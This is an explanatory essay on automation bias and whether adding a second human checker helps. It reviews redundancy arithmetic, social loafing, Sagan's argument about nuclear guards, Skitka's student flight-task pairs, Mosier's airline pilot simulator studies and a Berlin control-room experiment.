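# Two-person crews, layered review and automation bias

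## Automation bias and the reasoning behind a second checker

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of looking at the evidence oneself. A diner shows it by paying the total on a restaurant bill because the till printed it, without checking the dishes listed above. This is usually harmless, since the till is usually right. The habit matters where machines are very reliable but not perfect and a mistake can kill, such as on flight decks, in hospital wards, in the control rooms of chemical plants, and lately in military headquarters where software proposes people and buildings for attack.

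Psychologists divide the mistakes caused by automation bias into two types. A commission error means following a machine's wrong recommendation although other available information contradicts it, as when a driver follows the satnav past a no-entry sign in plain view. An omission error means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a driver sees that the blind-spot warning light is off, changes lane without looking round, and hits a motorcycle that the sensor missed. Unlike a commission error, an omission error leaves no recommendation for somebody else to question.

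The protection against both is the cross-check, which compares a machine's output with the raw data behind it. People cross-check less the longer a machine works well. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) connects this to what other researchers have termed learned carelessness. Each time the data confirm the machine's output, the operator has a little more reason to think the check was unnecessary. Operators therefore watch a reliable machine less closely, and are more likely to miss its rare failures.

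The usual remedy is to add a second person. Instead of having one operator do and check a task alone, an employer has two people check the same output at the same time (a parallel check) or one after the other (a sequential check). Armies extend the sequential check into a sign-off chain, the series of people who must approve a strike. Each of them has to approve a machine-nominated target, meaning a person, building or object that software proposes for attack.

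### The arithmetic of redundancy

Engineers have long built redundancy into critical systems by providing more than one means of doing a job, so that all of them must fail before the system does. Jonathan Bendor illustrated the idea with car brakes, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces. If a car has two braking circuits, and each fails one time in 10, both fail together one time in 100. A third circuit reduces that to one time in 1,000. The same reasoning supports adding a second checker, since two people who each miss one error in 10 would both miss the same error one time in 100.

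The calculation assumes that the two people miss errors independently. The chance that both miss an error is the chance that one misses it multiplied by the chance that the other misses it *given that the first already has*. The answer is 1 in 100 only if that second chance stays at 1 in 10. If it rises to 1 in 2, because the errors that fool one person tend to fool another, the pair misses 1 in 20. If it rises to certainty, the second checker adds nothing. The calculation also assumes that each person's own miss rate stays at 1 in 10 when they work as a pair. Brake circuits meet that condition because adding a second circuit doesn't change how the first one works. Colleagues are aware of each other, and they break these conditions in at least four ways.

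### How people stop being independent

A common-mode failure is one cause that defeats several safeguards at once. Design researcher Don Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives the DC-10 airliner as the classic case, describing an accident that destroyed the one part of the fuselage through which all three of the plane's redundant hydraulic lines ran. Human checkers can fail in the same way when they rely on the same misleading source. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 errors and a lone checker misses 100 of them, 50 of which rest on a false record that would mislead anybody who read it. A second checker who reads the same record will miss those 50 too, plus about 3 of the others, so the pair lets 53 errors through, rather than the 10 expected if their misses were independent. A third checker lowers the number to 50, and after that only a different source of information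 can lower it further, however many checkers are added.

The second difficulty is social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone. The French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann observed this in men pulling ropes. As Schimmel and Daniel recount in *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, if one man pulled with a force of 100, two together pulled with a force closer to 180 than 200. Ringelmann attributed the loss to poor timing. In 1974 Ingham and colleagues blindfolded people who were pulling alone but believed that others were pulling with them. They still pulled less hard, even though they had nobody to coordinate with. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, found the same effect in clapping and shouting and named it social loafing.

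Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, describes an experiment in which people wearing blindfolds and headphones shouted as loudly as they could, sometimes believing that one or five others were shouting with them. They shouted less when they thought they had company, but the difference disappeared once they were given individual microphones and told that each person's loudness could be measured. Harkins and Jackson found that putting names on people's work was not enough by itself. They asked people to list uses for an object, and those whose lists carried their names worked harder only if they believed that the others had the same object, so that somebody could compare the lists. Similarly, a signature on an approval form identifies the person who signed but doesn't show whether that person checked properly.

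Shepperd's review covers visual vigilance tasks as well as shouting. In these tasks people watch a display for something that seldom appears, much as they do when monitoring a reliable machine. Stephen Harkins and Kate Szymanski used such tasks in the late 1980s and found that people loafed on them too. In a pair of experiments, they found that loafing disappeared when the group had a standard for judging its own performance. Teams that check automation seldom have one, because nobody on an ordinary shift knows how many errors went unnoticed.

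Karau and Williams offered the most useful explanation of loafing in 1993. As Cymek and colleagues summarise it, people put effort into a shared task only as far as they expect the effort to help bring about something they value, so loafing need not be a sign of laziness. If a machine is wrong once in 100 outputs and the first checker misses 1 error in 10, the second checker's work changes the outcome once in 1,000 outputs. A busy person may quite sensibly attend to other duties instead. Cymek and colleagues add that one diligent person can in most cases cross-check a machine perfectly, which makes a partner's contribution look unnecessary. They also measured loafing among people checking automation.

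Distrust of a partner can do as much damage as trust. Kerr had people pump air towards a set target, some alone and some with a capable partner. Those whose partner worked hard pumped less than people working alone, apparently because they could rely on the partner's effort. Those whose partner seemed to be relying on them also pumped less, apparently to avoid being taken advantage of. Tiredness makes loafing worse. In *Social loafing under fatigue*, a study of 64 male students who worked for about 20 hours without sleep, performance fell over the night, and it fell further among those who worked as a group. The drop was smaller when the experimenters made each member's results public, which again suggests that the remedy is to make individual work visible.

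Deference is a different failure, because the person who defers may be trying hard. In April 1994 two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard, according to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*. The procedure called for the second pilot to confirm the identification independently. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, notes that this pilot could not get a clear view and stated only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. Social psychologists have described a similar effect among bystanders, called pluralistic ignorance. In an ambiguous situation people look to see whether anyone else seems worried, and if everybody does this, everybody concludes that nothing is wrong.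 In a blinded check, the second person checks after the first without seeing the first person's verdict. This removes the cue to defer, but it does not help when both people rely on the same misleading source.

Diffusion of responsibility means feeling less answerable for an outcome because others share it. It often occurs with loafing, but it can do harm even when nobody reduces their effort. Two reviewers may study a doubtful case as carefully as they would alone and each still approve it, because neither feels that the decision is really theirs. Evidence for this from outside the laboratory is thin. Norman cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had reviewed it. He suspects that the fault got through partly because there were so many reviewers. He may be right, but one crash can't establish this,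 and a hundred people reading the same faulty drawing would have missed the fault even if each had felt fully responsible.

### Sagan's argument about guards

After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that more guards could mean less security, and he gave three reasons.

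One problem with redundancy is that an added component can itself introduce a common-mode failure. Sagan gives the example of an aircraft engine that, in 40 per cent of its failures, catches fire or explodes and disables the others. A plane with one engine is lost whenever that engine fails. If engine failures are rare, a plane with two is lost almost only through fire or explosion. Either engine can cause this, so the risk is twice 40 per cent, or 0.8 of the single-engine risk. With three engines the risk is 1.2 times the single-engine risk, so the plane is less safe than with one. Boeing used a similar analysis in deciding on two engines for the 777. Among guards, the equivalent danger is an infiltrator, since each new recruit is another chance of hiring one.

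Sagan's second reason, social shirking, is another name for loafing and diffusion of responsibility. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risk because they believe a backup will protect them. He explains the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* this way. Managers at the rocket's manufacturer had supported postponing the launch in the cold, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that a second rubber seal backed up the first. The cold had stiffened both seals. Other researchers blame pressure to launch, or NASA's habit of accepting risks that nobody had proved unsafe, so the case illustrates overcompensation but doesn't prove it. In a sign-off chain, a first reviewer who overcompensates would pass doubtful cases upwards because somebody senior will look at them.

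As Bunn (2004) explains in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Sagan quantified the shirking by assuming that a single guard is 75 per cent effective and that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn objects that the result depends heavily on the choice to subtract, and changes if each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The table gives the chance, under both versions, that at least one member of the force does the job.

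| Number of guards | No shirking | 15 points off per addition (Sagan) | Multiplied by 0.85 per addition (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | over 99% | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | over 99% | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | over 99% | 0% | 91% |

Cymek and colleagues report Sagan's result as a gain for crews of two or three and a loss for anything larger. On these figures, three people do no better than two, four do about as well as one, and the loss starts at five. In Bunn's version, a guard force does not become less effective than a single guard until it has fourteen members. If each added guard brings a loss of only 5 per cent, effectiveness rises to nearly 100 per cent and stays there as many more guards are added.

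Bunn finds the gentler curve more plausible because many facilities around the world employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently do not believe that effectiveness collapses at six. This is weak support, since Sagan argues that such people misjudge the matter. Bunn's better point is that no public data establish the shape of the curve. He also names effects that could make a larger force more effective: guards who think themselves outnumbered may run, while a larger force may stand and fight, and a larger force has enough people for a rule that nobody works alone on a critical task. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, later built a computer simulation of Sagan's three reasons. Infiltration made security fall as guards were added, shirking made the fall worse, and overcompensation did not cause a fall by itself but left the system more exposed to infiltration.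 Because the simulation was built from Sagan's assumptions, it can show that they are consistent with one another, but not that guards behave that way.

Ghaffarzadegan reports that Apostolakis, objecting to Sagan, doubted that extra guards count as redundancy in the engineer's sense, since one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. One checker often can, so two people comparing a machine's output with its raw data resemble the brake circuits more closely than two guards at a gate do. They are therefore a fairer test of the arithmetic of redundancy.

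Automation bias is easier to study than shirking among guards. Bunn proposed measuring guard forces in mock attacks, but conceded that the guards always know when the exercise is on, which probably hides it. With automation, an experimenter can insert a wrong recommendation into an hour of correct ones and count how many people follow it, alone and in pairs. Linda Skitka and colleagues did roughly this with students in 2000, and the pairs did no better than the people working alone.

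## Student pairs against solo operators in a simulated flight task

The 2000 experiment compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students who worked alone. All used the same simulated flight display and the same monitoring aid, which was wrong at moments the experimenters had chosen. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000) reports that pairs were as likely as solo operators to make omission and commission errors. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the method and most of the numbers. It also describes an earlier experiment without pairs, which measured how much the aid changed one person's performance.

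### The task and the aid

NASA's Ames Research Center developed the software, which split a computer screen into four parts. In the first, the participant used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred on a symbol of the aircraft, a continuous task that took the most attention. In the second, the aircraft moved across a map, and the participant pressed a button whenever it passed a red or blue triangle, as if radioing its position. The third showed gauges, and the participant pressed one button when a single gauge entered its red zone and another when three did so together. The fourth displayed messages from the monitoring aid, which announced these events and recommended a response.

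In each experiment, participants had six chances to make an omission error, when the aid failed to announce an event, and six chances to make a commission error, when it recommended a response that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters told everyone that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that the gauges and the map were always right. Anyone who checked every message against the gauges and the map, and trusted them over the aid when they disagreed, would have made no commission errors. Participants didn't need expertise and didn't have to judge which source to believe, so the second person had an easier job than a second checker has in most workplaces.

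### One person, with and without the aid

In the earlier experiment 80 students worked alone, half of them with the aid and half without. Each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes, with 100 events in all. The aid failed to announce six of the events, so neither group received a prompt for them. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of these six events, while those with it missed 2.44, or 41 per cent. The scoring was lenient, since any response, even a wrong one, counted as noticing the event.

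Skitka also puts the aided group's accuracy on these six events at 65 per cent, but the group missed an average of 2.44, which makes its accuracy 59 per cent. That average fits the group's other scores, and an Aviation Today news story on the published version of the study also gives 41 per cent missed with the aid and 3 per cent without. The 65 per cent is probably the commission error rate, because aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

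The aid still improved average performance. On the 88 events where it worked properly, students who had it responded correctly to 83, compared with 72 for those without it. Over all 100 events, the aided group scored 88.67 and the unaided group 83.68. An employer therefore has good reason to keep such an aid and look for a safeguard against the particular errors it makes much more common.

The students underrated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. They relied on it anyway, which suggests that a warning about imperfect automation does little by itself. Students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both types, so people may share responsibility with a machine much as they do with a colleague. Those who estimated that the aid had failed more often made fewer errors.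 Skitka takes this to mean that the people who thought the aid most reliable erred least, but her measure counted estimated failures, so the result seems to mean the opposite. Students who checked the gauges more often may also have made fewer errors and found more of the aid's faults, which would explain the link.

### Adding a co-pilot

Psychology research gave reasons to expect a second person to help and reasons to expect the opposite. In 1920 Floyd Allport found that 93 per cent of the people he tested produced more word associations with others present than alone. Robert Zajonc later proposed that company strengthens whatever response already comes most readily, whether or not it is correct. If watching the gauges comes readily, a partner should improve it. Research on social loafing suggested the opposite. On Harkins and Szymanski's vigilance tasks, for example, people in groups of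 three made more than twice as many errors as they did alone.

For the crew experiment, Skitka recruited 144 students. She randomly assigned one member of each pair to be the pilot, who did the tracking and pressed every button, and the other to be the co-pilot. She taught both members every task and told them they were both responsible for monitoring the display. The co-pilot was also given 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio duties. Solo operators did everything except the multiplication. Each crew flew four trials instead of the earlier experiment's eight, with the same twelve faults, so the aid went wrong twice as often per trial.

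The experiment also tested two other remedies, training and an on-screen prompt. A third of the crews had normal training and heard that they *could* check the aid's messages against the gauges and the map. Another third heard that they *must* do so. The last third also had to verify everything, but they first learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half of the crews in each group saw "Verify" on the screen with each of the aid's recommendations.

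On average, a crew made 3.25 commission errors and 1.85 omission errors, out of six chances for each. Having a second person made no statistically significant difference to either type of error, and neither did the order to verify or the on-screen prompt. Only the training about automation bias made a significant difference, and only to commission errors.

### How well independent pairs would have done

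The pairs did worse than two independent checkers should have. An average of 3.25 commission errors in six chances is a rate of about 54 per cent. If two people each followed a wrong recommendation 54 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both would follow it about 29 per cent of the time (0.54 × 0.54). If the recommendation went through only when both followed it, a pair would make about 1.8 commission errors in six chances rather than 3.25. By the same calculation, a pair would miss about 0.6 unannounced events rather than 1.85.

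Redundancy helps even this ideal pair much less than it helps car brakes, because it works best with components that seldom fail. A second checker who misses 54 per cent of errors catches fewer than half of those the first one misses.

Like the arithmetic for the brakes, the benchmark assumes that each person checks as well in a pair as alone. It also assumes that whoever notices the error speaks up in time, that the partner accepts the correction, and that the errors are about equally likely to fool people. If three of the wrong recommendations fooled 90 per cent of people and the other three fooled 18 per cent, the average would still be 54 per cent, but two diligent, independent people would both follow 42 per cent of the wrong recommendations, or 2.5 out of six. Skitka does not give rates for the separate events, so the right benchmark may be somewhat above 1.8.

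She does not give separate averages for pairs and solo operators either, only the combined average of 3.25, which could in principle be consistent with a large benefit from working in pairs. If solo operators had averaged 3.9 commission errors and pairs 2.6, the pairs would have matched the benchmark exactly and the overall average would still be 3.25.

Two things count against this. First, the experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a real gap of 1.3 errors. Commission scores varied across crews with a standard deviation of 1.88, so with 48 crews on each side, a gap of that size would have come out significant more than nine times in ten. Second, solo operators with the normal instructions averaged 3.92 commission errors in the earlier experiment, and the normally trained group in the crew experiment, half of them pairs, averaged 3.84. If the pairs had met the benchmark,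 the group's average would have been about 3.2.

The comparison between experiments is loose, because the second had fewer trials and more frequent faults. It is less clear for omission errors. Solo operators and pairs together missed an average of 1.85 events, against 2.44 for the aided students in the earlier experiment. Pairs could account for the whole drop only if they missed about 1.3 events while solo operators still missed 2.4, and a gap that wide would probably have been statistically significant.

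The experiment is therefore good evidence that these pairs did worse than two independent checkers would have, but much weaker evidence that they did no better than one person. The test would more often than not have missed a benefit half the size of the benchmark's. If the co-pilot had stopped one in ten of the errors the pilot would otherwise have made, the average would have fallen from 3.25 to about 2.9, and the experiment would seldom have detected the difference. The published claim that teams and solo performers were "equally likely" to err is stronger than a non-significant difference can support.

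### What the co-pilots could have done

Loafing would explain the result, but so would the way the experimenters divided the work. Co-pilots also had to do sums such as 47 times 86, and could not watch the gauges while doing them. If the sums took most of their attention, each pair had only slightly more than one checker and could have done badly without any loafing. Real co-pilots have other duties too, so the setup isn't unrealistic, but the result applies to a colleague who checks alongside other work and may not apply to one who only checks.

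The pilot's control of the buttons also matters, more so for commission errors. When the aid failed to announce a gauge in the red zone, the gauge stayed there for ten seconds unless somebody responded, so a co-pilot who noticed had a little time to say so. When the aid recommended a wrong response, the pilot could carry it out with a single press, so the co-pilot had to look at the gauge, see the contradiction and object before that happened. The experiment tested a parallel check in which one partner could act without the other's agreement. Requiring both to agree would have given the co-pilot more chance to intervene, but it would also have given the pilot more reason to leave the checking to the co-pilot.

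Nobody recorded how often either person looked at the gauges, so we can't tell whether pilots checked less because they had a partner, whether co-pilots rarely checked, or whether co-pilots noticed errors and kept quiet. Making each person's checking visible might cure loafing, but a co-pilot who is too busy to check needs less work, and one who keeps quiet needs encouragement to interrupt. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that reduced effort by team members was only a speculative explanation in two aviation studies that found no advantage for teams, whereas later researchers measured cross-checking directly.

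### Why people followed the wrong advice

Skitka then investigated why people follow a computer's recommendation when the gauges contradict it. They may never look at the gauges, or they may look and still trust the computer more. A partner who mentions the gauge reading could prevent the error if the person never looked, but may not change the mind of someone who looked and trusted the computer anyway.

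Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which they were flying an airliner and heard a bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. Each student made 18 choices under different assumptions about how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and how far away the nearest airport was. A choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and -1 if it followed the gauges, and the average was 0.01. The students generally went with whichever source was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equal. She concluded that people in the simulated flight task had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looked at them and discounted them.

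In two further scenarios, one source called for action and the other indicated that nothing was wrong. In the first, 69 students driving a new car had to decide whether to stop because of a possible engine fault. In the second, 61 students supervising a nuclear reactor had to decide whether to shut it down. The students again showed no general preference for the computer, but they leaned towards acting, whichever source called for it. They did so more strongly when acting carried little risk, as when the driver could stop in a safe neighbourhood, or when doing nothing carried a lot, as when a faulty reactor might release radioactivity. In the flight task, the aid's wrong recommendations always involved pressing a button, while the gauges generally implied that no action was needed. Some of the commission errors may therefore reflect a preference for acting, which would mislead a person even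 if the recommendation came from a colleague rather than a computer.

The scenarios are only indirect evidence about the flight task. They gave students the gauge readings and the exact reliability of each source, and did not require them to keep a circle centred at the same time. They show that students use contradicting information when they are given it and have time to consider it. That students in the flight task never looked at such information is an inference, since no one tracked their eyes. Aviation Today raises another possibility, that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt his own grasp of the situation rather than suspect a computer fault.

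If the inference is right, it also explains why a pair can fail without any false evidence. Both partners could see the gauges, which were correct, but the aid's message gave them both an answer, and a reason not to look for themselves, at the same moment.

### Training people about the bias

Training about automation bias was the only remedy that made a measurable difference. Skitka reports that crews who had it made fewer commission errors than both other groups. They averaged 2.59, compared with 3.31 for crews told only that they must verify the aid's messages and 3.84 for crews with normal training.

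Her figures give stronger evidence that bias training improved on the normal instructions than that it improved on a plain order to verify. For the effect of training, she reports an F statistic of 12.80, which compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them. With 32 crews in each group, the averages and standard deviations she lists produce an F of only about 3.8. That is still significant, and so is the gap between bias training (2.59) and the normal instructions (3.84). The gap between bias training and the order to verify (3.31) is small enough to be chance.

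The bias-trained crews still followed 43 per cent of the wrong recommendations, minutes after hearing that people make this mistake. They did no better than anyone else at noticing events that the aid had missed. A likely reason is that a wrong recommendation appears at a definite moment, when a trained person can remember to check it. Nothing signals an event that the aid has missed, so crews have to watch the gauges constantly to catch one, which is the work that the aid was supposed to relieve. The "Verify" prompt had the same limitation, because it could appear only when the aid displayed a message. It also appeared with every recommendation, right or wrong, so it did not help crews tell which ones to doubt.

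The experiment does not show how long the effects of the training would last. The students flew the trials straight after it, with a short practice session in between, and the study did not follow them over weeks of working with an aid that was nearly always right, when people have most reason to stop checking. Skitka also does not say whether the trained crews became slower to act on correct recommendations, which would be a drawback in a real cockpit.

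The students had only a few minutes' practice and were working for course credit, whereas airline pilots have years of training, including in working as a crew. Skitka's collaborators at NASA Ames ran a companion experiment with professional pilots, but every pilot flew with a partner, so it had no solo operators for comparison.

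## Airline pilots in two-person simulator crews

Airline pilots might be expected to resist a wrong alert better than Skitka's students did. Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist who worked with Skitka on the student experiments, tested pilots in two simulator studies, alone in the first and in pairs in the second.

### A false fire alert

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported on the solo pilots, who were used to "glass cockpits", which show flight information on computer screens. Their simulated flights gave them chances to make both omission and commission errors. The best-known event was a false engine-fire alert, which the researchers used again in the crew study.

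Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the screen that reports engine faults falsely showed an engine fire. Almost all of the pilots shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them before the flight of five other indicators they could use to confirm a fire. The article does not specify whether the pilots flew alone or in pairs.

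In a questionnaire after the flight, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Yet they had shut the engine down on the message alone. There was a case for acting on the alert, because an airliner can keep flying with one engine shut down, while a real fire could destroy it. Skitka's students also leaned towards acting when the risk of acting was low.

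A calculation shows how much the pilots could have learned by checking the other indicators. Suppose that a fire alert is right 99 times in 100, and that each of the five other indicators independently appears in nine out of ten real fires and never appears without a fire. With the alert alone, the odds of a fire are 99 to 1. If one other indicator shows nothing, the odds fall to about 10 to 1, and if two show nothing, they are about even. If all five show nothing, the chance of a fire is about 1 in 1,000. Real indicators are less independent than this, but a pilot who checked several of them would still have had good reason to doubt the alert.

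Pilots do respond to contradictions when they notice them. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) describes a later experiment in which Mosier and other colleagues gave pilots conflicting information about a fault. The pilots took longer to reach a diagnosis, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. When the experimenters hurried them, as a fire alert would, they searched much less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses.

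Cockpit design adds to the difficulty. Skitka's students could see their gauges all the time. Mosier points out that data in a modern cockpit are often layered behind simple displays and change with the aircraft's mode, so a pilot may have to find the contradicting information before checking anything. A second pilot could search while the first flies the plane, if he suspects there is something to find.

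### Indicators that pilots remembered but never saw

Mosier reports that many pilots in both studies remembered several confirming signs of fire that had not been there, and used them to justify shutting the engine down. She calls this phantom memory. It occurred among crews as well as solo pilots, so a colleague looking at the same panel did not prevent it.

Mosier thinks experience may be partly to blame. Early pilots found their way mostly by looking outside, for instance at railway tracks. Pilots of modern airliners mostly judge whether their instruments agree with one another, a property she calls coherence. An experienced pilot knows what the whole panel should look like during an engine fire, and may mentally fill in the rest after seeing one part.

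It matters whether a pilot misread the panel during the emergency or misremembered it after the flight. A colleague who looked at the panel separately could correct a misreading. If the pilot's memory filled in the missing indicators afterward, those indicators played no part in the decision, and he may never have looked for them. Some pilots may also have been giving the experimenters a respectable reason for what they had done. Recollections collected after the flight can't distinguish between these explanations. Mosier also does not say whether both members of a crew remembered the same missing indicators, which would show whether the partners had formed the same false picture.

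Whichever explanation is right, people's own accounts are poor evidence that they cross-checked a machine. Someone who approved a wrong recommendation may sincerely describe supporting evidence that did not exist. This also weakens a finding that Mosier cites from pilots' incident reports. Pilots who wrote about equipment problems tended to describe checking one indicator against another, while those who wrote about nearby traffic in clear weather tended to describe reacting to what they saw. Pilots may not have made these decisions the way they remember making them.

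In January 1992 an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into mountains several miles short of the airport. According to an account that Mosier quotes, the pilots probably intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the plane was in a different mode, in which their setting of "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses just under 900 feet a minute, so the plane was descending nearly four times too fast. The two settings look much alike, so a second pilot who glanced at the numbers would have seen roughly what he expected. To catch the error, he would have had to check the mode or notice how fast the plane was losing height.

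### The missing solo pilots

Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell published the crew study in 2001. Skitka, who ran her experiment with students alongside it, reports that the researchers tested the crews in the mini-ACFS, a NASA Ames simulator. She concludes from both experiments that automation bias remains a problem even when people have a human backup.

That conclusion is well supported, since professional crews still made these errors. It is much less certain whether they made them as often as solo pilots. Every pilot in the crew study had a partner, so the crews can only be compared with the solo pilots in the 1998 study, who may have differed in experience, instructions or the events they faced. Any of these differences could hide a benefit from the second pilot, even if the error rates were identical. Among these experiments, only the one with students compared pairs and solo operators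 directly, and it was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

The fire alert would be a poor test of whether a second pilot helps, even with a solo group for comparison. If 95 per cent of solo pilots shut the engine down, pairs who judged independently would still do so 90 per cent of the time, assuming either pilot could prevent the shutdown. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference would require more than 400 solo pilots and as many crews. An event that half of solo pilots misjudged would be far more useful, because independent pairs would get it wrong only a quarter of the time, and the researchers could detect the difference with about 60 of each.

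By the same arithmetic, adding people does little to prevent an error that nearly everyone makes. Even if ten pilots judged the alert independently, and any one of them could stop the shutdown, all ten would agree to it about 60 per cent of the time. Making each of them more likely to check the other indicators would help much more than adding an eleventh pilot.

Another comparison suggests that automation can greatly affect professionals. Aviation Today reports a study by other researchers in which 25 per cent of pilots using paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 per cent of crews using equipment that sensed the state of the aircraft automatically. If the pilots with paper checklists also flew in crews, the automated equipment tripled the rate even with a colleague present. The story doesn't include either that detail or the number of people tested, so the comparison is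 suggestive at most.

### Training crews to check each other

Airline crews have a clear advantage over Skitka's pairs because airlines train them to work as a team. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, traces this training to accidents caused by poor teamwork. One United Airlines flight ran out of fuel, and an Eastern Air Lines plane crashed while its crew was distracted by a faulty landing-gear indicator. Airlines and government responded in the 1980s by developing crew resource management, which teaches pilots to use all the information, equipment and people available to them.

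One of its techniques is called Verbalize, Verify, Monitor. A pilot states an intended action aloud, a colleague confirms that it fits the crew's goal, and both watch the result. For example, the pilot steering a plane across an unfamiliar airport calls out each turn before making it. Crews also learn to expect mistakes, so pointing one out carries less stigma. This should help with one possible failure in the student experiment, where a co-pilot may have noticed a contradiction and kept quiet.

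Having one pilot announce an action for the other to confirm may help less when the alert is false. If a pilot announces that he is shutting down engine 1 because of a fire, his colleague can check that he has chosen the right engine. But the colleague may have seen the same alert, and the shutdown fits what the crew is trying to do, so he has good reason to agree. The technique would protect better against automation bias if the second pilot had to name some evidence of the fire other than the alert.

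The training has also changed since the experiments. Shively and colleagues write that major airlines introduced their programmes in the 1990s, at first as classroom seminars on personality and leadership style, which many pilots disliked. Over two decades the emphasis moved to observable behaviour, which airlines now teach and assess in full flight simulators. The pilots Mosier tested had probably received the older training, if any. Crews trained the newer way might resist a false alert better, but they would still have to decide to look at the other indicators.

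*Flight Crew Teamwork and Decision-Making* examines serious events in commercial aviation between 2000 and 2020, and in most of them the captain was flying and the co-pilot was monitoring. This could be because junior pilots are slower to challenge senior ones than the other way round. But captains may also do more of the flying, or take over in difficult conditions, and either could explain the pattern. These events were also not tests of automation, so they are weak evidence about how a co-pilot would respond to a false alert that the captain believed.

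### Being accountable and feeling accountable

If people check less because they feel somebody else shares the responsibility, making them accountable might restore their effort. Mosier and colleagues tested this with the solo pilots in the 1998 study and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance.

They then found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance, and for how they used the automation, checked it against other information more often and made fewer errors. Mosier takes this as a sign that accountability encourages people to analyse what the instruments show instead of relying on intuition.

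The evidence that feeling accountable makes pilots check more is weaker than it looks, because the researchers made this comparison after seeing that the planned one had failed, and they did not assign pilots to feel accountable. A conscientious pilot may both feel responsible and check more, without one causing the other. If the pilots described their feelings after flying, their checking could also have shaped their answers, since pilots who had checked carefully and caught the errors would have good reason to say they had taken responsibility.

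*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), a conference paper by the same four researchers, tested accountability as a remedy in two groups of people. Its results also concern people who saw themselves as accountable, so the same objection applies. It may include some of the same pilots, in which case it adds little independent support.

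Other research is more encouraging about accountability in general. In a thesis at Arizona State University, Wilkins cites studies in which accountability reduced certain biases and led people to think in more complex ways. Wilkins also cites a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, separate from their experiment with pairs, as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but says it is unclear whether such findings apply to today's automated systems.

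Imposed accountability made no significant difference to the pilots, for at least two possible reasons. They may already have felt fully accountable, since airline pilots answer for their decisions every working day. In that case, the same instruction might affect students much more. Alternatively, the instruction may have made the pilots feel more accountable without leading them to look at the other indicators. If the first explanation is right, making people answer for a machine's output might lead them to check it more, provided they do not already feel responsible for it. If the second is right, an employer who wants more checking would do better to require a specific check, such as reading out two other indicators before shutting down an engine, and to record whether people do it.

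## Two people checking the same automation at the same time

Between 2007 and 2018, psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin ran a series of experiments on how often people look at the raw data when they have a partner. Skitka and Mosier had not measured this. Operators in a simulated control room had to click a button to see each piece of raw data, and the computer logged every click.

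### The simulated control room

Cymek and colleagues describe the version they used in 2016, which closely resembles the earlier ones. The screen imitates the control room of a chemical plant, and each operator does three jobs at once. One is ordering chemicals. For ten seconds the screen shows how much of a catalyst the plant has and how much it needs, and the operator mentally calculates the difference and types it in. Another is changing the coolant in two vessels by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. The vessels fill and drain at varying speeds, so operators can't fall into a routine, and even the fastest change takes between 14 and 38 seconds.

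The remaining job is to supervise an automatic system that runs several reaction chambers. The system displays a diagnosis for one chamber at a time, such as "temperature high", along with the action it is about to take, such as lowering the temperature. The readings behind the diagnosis, such as temperature, pressure, heat distribution and valve settings, stay hidden until the operator clicks on them. Each diagnosis depends on two readings, so a full cross-check takes two clicks. If the temperature turns out to be normal, the operator clicks "manual" to take control of the chamber. If the operator doesn't start a check within five seconds, the chamber disappears and another follows a few seconds later. Each click on a reading adds three seconds, so there is time to finish a check, but the orders and the coolant still need attention.

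This is a fairer test of a second checker than Skitka's flight task. Her co-pilots had sums to do and no control over the buttons, whereas both partners in the control room have the same duties and the same screen, and either can take over a chamber without having to persuade the other.

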